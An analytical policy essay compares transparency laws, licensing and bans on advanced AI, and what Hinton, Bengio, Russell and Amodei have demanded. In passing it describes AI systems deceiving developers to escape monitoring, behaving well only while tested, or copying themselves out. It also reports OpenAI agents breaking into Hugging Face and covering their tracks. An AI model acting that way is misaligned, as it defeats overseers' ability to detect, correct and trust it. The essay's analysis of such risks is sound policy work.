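California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent organisations that can assess AI systems, under a framework the California State Senate calls voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence, CIO Dive reports. The laws should make competent auditors easier to find, but SB 813 does not require developers to use one.

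### What disclosure can and cannot prevent

Publication makes a model safer only if it changes what somebody does, and it may change what the company does. Safety frameworks used to be voluntary, but under SB 53 a company can be fined for releasing a model without the protections it promised for that kind of model. The fine is small, at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue even for the smallest of the large developers, though a lawsuit would also embarrass the company. A bigger weakness is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a framework contains. The company writes its own promises and can change them, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SaferAI, a non-profit that grades AI companies' risk management, gave its top-rated company 35 percent and calculated that a company adopting the best practices of all its competitors would score only 59 percent.

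Disclosure may also change what governments do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments cannot track or respond to the risks unless developers reveal what their systems can do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. This is a good argument if the danger is a decade or more away, because a licensing authority would need standard tests, experienced auditors and a record of past incidents, which take time to develop. If the danger is only a few years away, the evidence may come too late. The first yearly summaries of incidents are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

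The record will also omit some of the most useful warnings. Under all three laws, a loss of control or a theft of model weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that copied itself to an outside server without deceiving or injuring anyone would probably fall outside both clauses. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and an AI regulator would want such a case reported.

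None of the three laws lets a state halt a training run, keep a model off the market, order a company to withdraw one or set a maximum level of risk. A developer could publish an honest assessment that its new model had a 10 percent chance of escaping human control, release it the same day and still comply with SB 53, if its own framework allowed the release. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in their findings, saying that they intend to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and asks whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk.

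Transparency rules may still be worth having. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that clear warning signs appear before a catastrophe, a 50 percent chance that the developer reports them and officials understand them, and a 20 percent chance that governments then act in time. Together, these chances imply that a transparency rule would prevent one catastrophe in twenty. For someone whose p(doom) is 15 percent, that would reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which is worth $75,000 a person at the official American value of life. The rule would be an excellent bargain, but the remaining risk would still be above 14 percent.

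These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows that a transparency rule is weakest at the last step. Governments are unlikely to act in time if they have no legal power to stop a model when the warning arrives. If a stronger rule already gave them that power, the chance that they act in time might rise from 20 to 60 percent, which would triple the value of the same disclosures.

### How licensing would work

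Licensing lets a government refuse to approve an AI system. Regulators already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and AI licensing would follow the same steps.

A licensing law could require a company to apply before it trains a model, before it uses one internally or before it sells one. Most products pose a risk mainly once they are sold, but an AI system that could take control from humanity might do so while its developer was still testing it. A licence required only at release could therefore come too late. Drug regulation in the United States addresses a similar problem by also requiring clearance before a company first tests a new drug on people. An AI regulator could likewise review the plans for a large training run, then review the model before internal use and again before release.

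In *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals from the campaign group ControlAI for that year's British summit on AI safety, Andrea Miotti argues that the burden of proof should lie with the developer, which would have to show that a model is safe before building it. Under the voluntary policies that AI companies were then adopting, he argues, a company could go on building more powerful models until a test showed that one was dangerous. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the company may continue under the voluntary policies but must stop under Miotti's rule.

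His examples of suitable evidence include proof that the developer understands how the model reaches its conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. He calls them only illustrations and admits that AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful model is safe.

More testing would not solve this. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A developer would need three million perfect tests to show a rate below one in a million, and 300 million for one in 100 million. The result would also hold only if the tests resembled real use, and a model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until it was released. The reactor engineers' method does not help either, because nobody can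 yet break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates.

After reviewing the evidence, the regulator would decide, and the effect of the whole scheme depends on the standard it applies.

| What the developer must show | Could it do so today? | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It ran the required tests and reported the results | Yes | Little more than a transparency rule |
| The tests found no dangerous capability | For some models | Stops models that fail, but misses dangers the tests do not cover |
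| The expected benefits exceed the expected harm | Depends on disputed estimates | Could allow an extinction risk of several percent |
| The yearly extinction risk is below one in 100 million | Not for a system with a plausible route to causing extinction | A ban until the science improves |

A scientist who asks for "licensing" may thus be asking for a formality or for a ban. Drug regulators approve treatments that kill some patients if they save enough others, so the comparison with medicines does not settle which. The comparison with nuclear power suggests a stricter standard. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor should raise nearby residents' risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1 percent of its existing level. About one American in 500 dies of cancer each year, so the goal allows an added risk of roughly one in 500,000 a year. The middle of Hinton's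 range corresponds to 0.54 percent a year, which is about 2,700 times higher. An AI regulator could set a far more lenient standard than Russell's and still have to refuse a licence for superintelligence.

After granting a licence, the regulator would have to monitor the model and be able to withdraw the licence. Developers keep modifying their models, so the licence would have to say which changes require a new application. Miotti proposes that governments prepare to halt a training run or shut off access to a model quickly, and that they hold regular drills, such as having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. These measures work only while the model stays on computers that the company controls. If a developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, withdrawing the licence does not remove the copies.

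Licensing would also miss any developer outside the regulator's reach, and regulators make mistakes. If 80 percent of the danger comes from projects that need a licence, and the regulator correctly refuses 70 percent of the dangerous ones, licensing would prevent 56 percent of the danger. That would reduce a p(doom) of 15 percent to 6.6 percent, a drop of 8.4 points, compared with 0.75 in the earlier example. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the 8.4-point drop would be much smaller if refused companies moved abroad or if the dangerous models were good at passing tests. But licensing can reduce the risk without requiring a government to find new powers in the middle of an emergency. It also rewards safety research, since a company that wants to sell a powerful model has to learn how to show that the model is safe.

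### Outright and conditional bans

Under a prohibition, the government does not have to judge each model. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright, with no end date or conditions for lifting the ban, because its members do not expect to find a safe way to use them.

The best-known call for a ban on AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed when the Institute released it, and the total later passed 100,000 as members of the public added their names.

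In practice this prohibition is close to a licensing rule with a very strict standard of proof. Neither would let anyone build superintelligence today, and both could allow it once the science was good enough. But a licensing authority could accept one company's evidence over the objections of most scientists, while the Statement requires broad agreement in the field. The Statement also requires public support, so a system that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if most people did not want it. Unlike a safety test alone, this condition answers the objection that a company has no right to gamble with eight billion lives.

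The Statement is a few lines long and does not say how many experts make a consensus, how anyone would measure public support, or which government would decide that both conditions had been met. It also defines the AI it would ban by its abilities, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, so an enforceable law needs a test that inspectors can apply before training.

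### Enforcing a ban

Most proposals use computing power as that test. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count because few companies can make them and they fill large data centres.

Miotti would have the largest models banned and the next tier licensed. No company could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Above a second, lower limit, a company would need to show a regulator that its model was safe. Smaller projects would carry on as before. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power that makes a model subject to SB 53, so it would cover every model for which California requires a safety plan.

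He would exempt a single international institution, which he calls the Multinational AGI Consortium, and let it work above the limit in a closed and heavily guarded facility. It would study how to control advanced AI, adjust the limits, and build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had convincing evidence of safety. This would remove the competition that makes companies hurry, but the most dangerous work would continue in one place. A mistake there could still be fatal, and whoever controlled the institution would hold enormous power.

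Miotti expected one country to set a national limit and then draft a treaty. Members would use export controls on chips and, if necessary, sanctions against countries that refused to join. Miotti hoped that most leading AI powers would sign within a year of the 2023 summit, but no such treaty followed.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit whose president is Nate Soares, published a draft agreement that sets out verification in more detail. The agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and allow monitoring of them. Governments would find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and move the chips to facilities that inspectors could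 monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that hid a smaller cluster could hardly exceed the 10²⁴ limit in secret.

A fixed limit becomes weaker over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 64 times as many. Miotti deals with this by letting his institution lower the limit. MIRI's draft goes further and prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is much more intrusive, because it is harder for inspectors to see what a mathematician is working on than to count chips. Companies have already trained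 models with well over 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement also has to control what they do to improve those models.

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Even a perfectly enforced ban only gives researchers more time. If safety researchers removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a p(doom) of 15 percent would fall to about 5 percent over a ten-year ban. If they learned nothing, the risk would still be 15 percent, and people would have gone without the benefits of the banned AI for a decade. A supporter of a conditional ban therefore also needs a reason to think the research will succeed, or must be willing to keep the ban until it does.

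### Estimates of the effect

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made one of the few attempts to estimate how much stronger action would help. He sketched several levels of political will. Under Plan D, roughly the situation today, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Under Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development. He tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and about 7 percent under Plan A. He now expects a smaller reduction in risk from Plan D to Plan A.

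In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of how such a plan could unfold. Greenblatt contributed to the scenario, which depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Critics can examine the written steps for ones that would fail, but a scenario cannot measure how much risk each step removes.

The figures of 45 and 7 percent are one informed person's judgement and are not based on past cases. Each covers a whole situation, so they do not separate the effect of a legal limit on training from that of the extra safety research a slower pace would allow. Governments might also agree to Plan A only after something had gone badly wrong. The strongest agreements might then be made in the worlds where AI had proved hardest to control, in which case comparing the risk in the two situations would understate what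 the agreement achieved. Greenblatt's revision went the other way, which suggests that such estimates change easily.

Still, a rough estimate can be useful if the conclusion holds even when the estimate is far off. The original figures imply a reduction in risk of 38 percentage points. If that were ten times too high, the true reduction would be 3.8 points, worth $380,000 a person at the official value of life, or more than four years of American GDP per person. Plan A would then justify a very large sacrifice on the cost-benefit standard, even if the official value of life is too high for a risk this large.

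Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would require a stricter policy. A 7 percent risk spread over thirty years is about 0.24 percent a year, or about 240,000 times that limit. Someone who accepted both the limit and Greenblatt's original estimate would have to oppose building superintelligence even under Plan A, and support keeping the ban until researchers had reduced the risk much further.

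## What have Hinton, Bengio and Russell asked governments to do?

In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Any criticism that they demand too little must therefore be based on what they asked for before then, or on the milder rules they also support. Their demands differed most in the early years.

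### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. They also wanted lasting measures, including an AI regulator, official tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

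Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. Hinton and LeCun did not sign, although someone falsely added LeCun's name in the first days. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either, and no leading company paused.

Hinton still worked for Google when the letter came out, and he told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company publicly before leaving. After he left in May 2023, he gave CNN another reason for not signing: he did not think anyone could stop the progress of AI, because researchers in China would carry on if those in America stopped. He also told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". His doubts about whether a pause could happen leave open whether it would be desirable.

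A six-month pause does little to keep risk below a threshold, because companies could resume training afterwards even if no one had shown that the next model was safe. The letter also sets a stricter standard, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. A licensing authority might apply this standard, but the letter does not assign that job to any authority.

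Whether the pause meets the cost-benefit standard depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. On Bostrom's figures, a six-month delay at a 15 percent extinction risk has to lower that risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. If safety researchers removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year, six months would lower it by about 1.6 points, and the pause would meet the standard. If they removed only a tenth, six months would lower it by about 0.8 points, and the pause would narrowly fail. Both results assume that the pause would have delayed superintelligence by the full six months.

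### What they signed together

After the pause letter, the three men mostly signed the same documents.

| Date | Document | What governments should do | Hinton | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Pause, if companies do not stop by themselves | No | Yes | Yes |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Nothing specific | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | Licensing, with a power to halt development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
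| August 2024 | Letter supporting California's SB 1047 | Safety duties without a licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prohibition of certain uses and behaviours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The October 2023 paper, which *Science* published in revised form in May 2024, is the most detailed of these. In it, about two dozen scientists and scholars asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For exceptionally capable future models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, to halt it if a model showed worrying capabilities, and to require security strong enough to keep out hostile states' hackers. They wanted developers to have to show that their plans keep the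 risk within acceptable limits, but gave no figure for those limits.

In that paper, all three asked for more than transparency. They want governments to have the power to refuse a model, which no American state has yet given itself. But being "ready" to license future models is weaker than licensing present ones, and the strength of a licensing rule depends on the missing figure.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. Under a ban on behaviour, unlike a ban on a class of systems, a company could legally build a model able to take control from humanity as long as the model had not yet tried. To satisfy Russell's threshold,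 the company would have to show beforehand that the model would almost certainly never try.

### Hinton: more research, then a ban, then a medicines agency

When Hinton began to warn the public in 2023, he offered few policies. At a conference in Toronto that June, he said that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one trying to work out how to stop it taking over, and he suggested a more even split. His most consistent request since then has been for more safety research. In December 2024, in the BBC interview where he gave his 10 to 20 percent estimate, he said that only government regulation could force the big companies to do more of it. In April 2025 he told the American broadcaster CBS that the companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety, much more than they were using at the time.

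A rule requiring companies to devote a third of their computing power to safety research would compel them to spend money but give nobody the power to stop a model, so it is neither a transparency rule nor a licence. The cost would be smaller than it sounds. Bove reports that analysts expected American companies to invest more than $600 billion in AI in 2026. A third of that is about $200 billion, or some 0.7 percent of American GDP. This is only a rough guide, since the investment also pays for buildings and for chips that will run for years. Still, Jones's main case justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP, more than twenty times as much, on a risk of 1 percent, which is a tenth of Hinton's lowest figure. Under a threshold, the rule would achieve nothing by itself, because a company could devote a third of its computing power to safety research, learn very little and release its model anyway.

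Hinton thinks governments can regulate AI without damaging the industry. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation would hold back innovation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In Punto Informatico's Italian report *Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls Vance's remarks absurd nonsense that shows total ignorance of the dangers, and says Vance is wrong to think that regulating AI means killing it.

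Eight months later Hinton signed the Statement on Superintelligence, asking for a prohibition with no end date. This is compatible with his earlier view that a six-month pause was unrealistic, because a person can ask for a rule that he doubts governments will adopt. The Statement also covers fewer systems than the pause letter did, since a company could keep improving its chatbots well beyond GPT-4 as long as it stopped short of superintelligence.

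Hinton took his warning to the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at a private briefing to which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had invited members of both parties. According to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), the speakers Sanders announced were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the platform without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. Almost everyone who came to the briefing was a Democrat. The only Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said afterwards that even a 1 percent chance of the danger would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026),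 a South Korean report.

The event was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody gave sworn testimony and there is no official transcript, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out. The public knows only what the participants told reporters. Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and added, "We need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

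That was a demand for a slowdown, though he did not say how governments should bring it about. An automatically generated summary on HuffPost Greece's page also credits him with proposing a law about off switches for advanced models, but SBS attributes that idea to members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and would create a way for the government to order a shutdown. Kennedy had a separate bill, and Senator Rand Paul blocked his attempt to pass it quickly.

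Eight days after the briefing, Hinton explained his views further to *The Atlantic*. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he considered the AI companies' own calls to slow down better than nothing but not good enough. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators to test the models. He said the argument that had worked best with the lawmakers was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that checks medicines for safety. He also said that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was "not to stop people developing things".

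This is hard to reconcile with "We need to slow down", which he had said the week before, or with the call for a prohibition he had signed. Perhaps he wants to steer AI in general and to stop only superintelligence. The Statement would then be an exception to his usual view of regulation, and his remark about slowing down may refer to the final stage before superintelligence. But he has not explained it that way in these interviews, and a legislator would have trouble turning all three statements into one law.

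Testing by independent evaluators is only a transparency rule if the government cannot act on the results. In October 2026, Hinton called for an authority like those for medicines, which could act on them. His proposal amounts to licensing at the point of release. The comparison with medicines also implies that the regulator would weigh benefits against harm.

A regulator that did so with Jones's model, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, would reject a superintelligence with a 15 percent extinction risk if the only expected benefit was faster economic growth, but would approve it if it was also expected to halve the death rate. The Statement that Hinton signed would forbid it in both cases, so his two demands can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

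### Hinton's appeal in Dublin

On 13 November 2026 Hinton spoke to the leaders of the 27 European Union countries in Dublin, at their first summit on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that competitiveness came first on the agenda. The other invited speaker was Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. According to Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*, Mistral had not joined the American executives' calls for a slowdown, which it saw as a tactic to protect their lead, and it wanted Europe to redouble its efforts. The article adds that observers expected no major decision from the meeting.

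Accounts of what Hinton said come from the politicians who heard him. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said that Hinton, while making clear that he was "a scientist, not a policy expert", had argued strongly for global governance and regulation of AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that he wanted Europe to start it. McCurry quotes both in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Von der Leyen also said that the discussion included a comparison with medicines, which companies test intensively before release, but she did not say who had raised it.

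The demand for global governance is about who should make the rules. It could mean a treaty that bans large training runs, with inspectors in every data centre, or a set of voluntary standards. Neither test of proportion can be applied until someone specifies which. The leaders seem to have preferred the weaker version. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said afterwards that the EU could draw on its experience with its AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). He also said the leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027, which is nearly five months into the year that Hinton gave Congress.

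Hinton may have been right to leave the details to others, since a scientist who knows how neural networks learn has no special knowledge of treaty law. But he could have repeated the specific demand in the Statement he had signed a year earlier, and neither Martin nor von der Leyen mentioned a ban in their remarks.

### Bengio: licences, treaties and an infinitesimal risk

Bengio asked for licensing much earlier, when he testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the same month he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent. He wanted licences for organisations and people developing powerful AI, standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. He also asked for international coordination and much more research on making AI safe and on defending society against dangerous AI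 built by others.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio writes that some outcomes, such as human extinction, would be so catastrophic that they need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". This is a risk threshold like Russell's, but without a number. Even if "infinitesimal" meant as much as one in 10,000, a policy would have to remove 99.95 percent of a 20 percent risk to meet it. The licensing scheme in the earlier invented example removed 56 percent.

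He drew part of the conclusion himself. If all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, he wrote, humanity could apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI of human-level ability, which would amount to a prohibition. But he thought competition between companies and countries made such coordination unlikely, so he recommended safety research, regulation and treaties together. In 2024, then, he was publicly asking governments to do less than his standard required. The Statement on Superintelligence closed most of that gap the following year.

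In his essay, he also argues against waiting for evidence before passing stronger laws. An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working nonstop to improve AI, so the step from human-level systems to superintelligence might take only months. Laws, regulators and treaties take years and sometimes decades, so governments that waited until human-level AI existed would start too late. He adds that lawmakers usually repair a law after companies find a loophole in it, but they might not get many chances to do so if a superintelligence is looking for the loopholes. If he is right, the case for starting with disclosure and tightening the rules later is weak for the systems that might cause extinction.

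Bengio's reasoning about the benefits of AI is less complete. He imagines medical breakthroughs that double life expectancy, but says the bet is not worth much if we also risk all dying or losing our freedom and democracy. In Jones's model, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 would accept the risk of extinction for that benefit, even at Bengio's figure of 20 percent. Bengio has a good reply, which is that society could slow down, find the cure for cancer "a bit later" and make the technology safer in the meantime.

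Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science advised by an international panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The 2026 edition has about 100 contributors and 220 pages but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. The governments involved disagree about regulation, and a common text is possible because it describes risks and possible remedies without choosing between policies. Climate scientists follow the same rule in their reports for the UN. The lack of recommendations is therefore no evidence that Bengio opposes licensing or a ban.

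When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio spoke to Transformer about policy as a researcher, not as chair. He said an international agreement was in the rational interest of the countries concerned, because each wants the others to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. He did not expect a treaty from the AI summit in Delhi that month, but thought informal coordination there could help.

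Bengio spoke with more urgency after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 he told a reporter that humanity was losing control of AI and that governments must manage it through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", with protections similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He added that society needs time to put these in place, which suggests a slowdown. The next day Canada and Germany announced 300 million Canadian dollars, about US$216 million, for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop AI designed to be safe. Such research matters because the Statement he signed would allow its ban on superintelligence to end only if somebody finds a safe way to build it.

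Bengio was also hopeful in an interview from the same month. He compared the situation to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments took drastic measures within weeks of understanding the danger. He thought they might soon act as fast on AI. DCNews' Romanian summary, *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*, reports this as a prediction, so it is not a new demand.

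Bengio's latest request is the broadest. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, published on 24 November 2026, the reporter paraphrased him as wanting companies, governments and the staff of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable AI. If the paraphrase is accurate, Bengio now wants a halt that would begin with today's frontier models, well before anyone reaches superintelligence. Its scope would resemble that of the pause requested in the letter he signed in March 2023, but without the six-month minimum.

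### Russell: the developer must prove it

Russell testified at the same Senate hearing as Bengio in July 2023 and made more concrete proposals. He said people should have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine. He also said developers should have to shut down a system if it broke into other computers or copied itself, and regulators should be able to have a system recalled from the market if it broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists make biological weapons. The right to know is a transparency rule, but the shutdown and recall rules go further than any of the three state laws.

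The Hugging Face attack is the kind of event Russell had in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, so his proposal would have legally required OpenAI to switch the system off. But a shutdown rule applies only after a system has misbehaved, and someone must notice in time. That is good enough for an agent that steals data, but it may not be for a system clever enough to hide until it can no longer be stopped. A shutdown rule alone would therefore not satisfy Russell's own limit on extinction risk of one in 100 million a year.

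Russell's main demand deals with this problem by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risk is low enough before they build a dangerous system. He has long worked towards such proofs. In 2016, as Bove notes, he founded a research centre at Berkeley to develop AI that is "provably beneficial" to humanity. When he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he commented that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause extinction. Because nobody can yet provide the proof, this requirement would for now prevent companies from building superintelligence, as a ban would.

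At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Russell criticized governments. He told the news agency AFP that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a "total dereliction of duty". He believed the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing, and said some had told him so in private, but that their investors would dismiss any who stopped alone. In his view, only governments acting together could end the race. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, which carries the interview, describes this as a call for governments to pull the brakes.

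That was a demand for at least a slowdown, though Russell named no particular law. His immediate aim in Delhi was modest. The three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from companies, and he said he had come because it helps if each government understands the problem. A few months earlier, he had already said how low the risk must be and who must prove it. With that limit in mind, his request is much more definite than it might seem beside the extreme warning in the interview.

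### Does the charge of a gap hold?

The strongest demand that all three have made, a conditional ban on superintelligence, comes close to satisfying a risk threshold because nobody could build the most dangerous systems until the science improved. But scientists might reach a broad consensus that superintelligence was "safe" while still seeing a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit. The ban also wouldn't cover weaker systems that could cause a catastrophe. Russell has given a number for the acceptable risk, Bengio has described it only in words, and Hinton has not said publicly how small it would have to be.

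The same demand may even be too strong by the cost-benefit standard. In the earlier example built on Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would do best if AI were launched after about two years, when the risk had fallen to about 10 percent. There would be no broad consensus on safety at that level of risk, so the Statement would keep the ban in force for much longer. A supporter of the ban can answer that future generations count too, or that AI may bring wealth without much longer lives, in which case a 10 percent risk is also too high in Jones's model. Either way, the three men have not asked for too little by this standard.

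They have also supported much milder bills. All three backed SB 1047, and Hinton and Bengio supported New York's RAISE Act in 2025. Even the stricter version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed that June did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Neither bill would meet a demand for a risk threshold, because a developer could judge the risk itself and go ahead.

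The scientists can support such a bill and still want a ban, because supporting a measure that reduces a danger doesn't imply approval of the activity that causes it. Their support would count against them only if they presented the mild bill as sufficient, or if passing it made a stronger law less likely.

The charge of asking for too little therefore fails against Bengio and Russell for almost the whole period. They asked for a pause in March 2023, for licensing or something close to it that July, and for a conditional ban in 2025. The remaining complaint against them is that some of their proposals were vague. The charge has some force against Hinton before October 2023, when he was warning of extinction but had endorsed no rule that could stop a model. It is weaker for the next two years, when his strongest demand was the joint paper's call for governments to be ready to license and halt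 development. After October 2025 it fails against him too, if he is judged by his strongest demand.

On 23 September 2026, a week after Hinton's briefing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before a company could deploy one. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The supporters quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but not Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

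Hinton did not endorse the bill by appearing at Sanders's briefing, and a signatory of the Statement could reasonably object to the bill because it would make the ban permanent, whereas the Statement allows governments to lift the ban once its conditions are met. But the day after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Hinton told *The Atlantic* that regulation should not stop people developing things. In his interviews that autumn, he said he wanted slower progress and an agency to test AI models. A senator who knew him only from those interviews might not have guessed that he had signed a call for a ban.

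## What have scientists who build the systems asked for?

Unlike Hinton, Bengio and Russell, Dario Amodei runs a company that sells advanced AI. He began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he is its chief executive. In a 2025 interview he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". For most of the following year, the American AI laws he supported would have required companies to disclose their safety plans but given no one the power to stop a model.

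Amodei's estimate is hard to compare with Hinton's. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, objects that few people outside the field know what "really, really badly" means, and that Amodei gave the number only because an interviewer asked for it. The estimate might cover an AI-backed dictatorship or an engineered plague as well as extinction. But even if extinction made up only a tenth of the estimate, that 2.5 percent, spread over thirty years, would be about 84,000 times Russell's limit.

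### Why he started with disclosure

In June 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article and proposed a federal transparency standard instead, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. The standard would require developers of powerful models to adopt testing policies and publish how they planned to reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something similar, but he argued that companies might become less willing to disclose this information as their models grew more powerful.

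The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July. Anthropic then published a more detailed transparency proposal, and in September it endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law. It later supported the laws in New York and Illinois.

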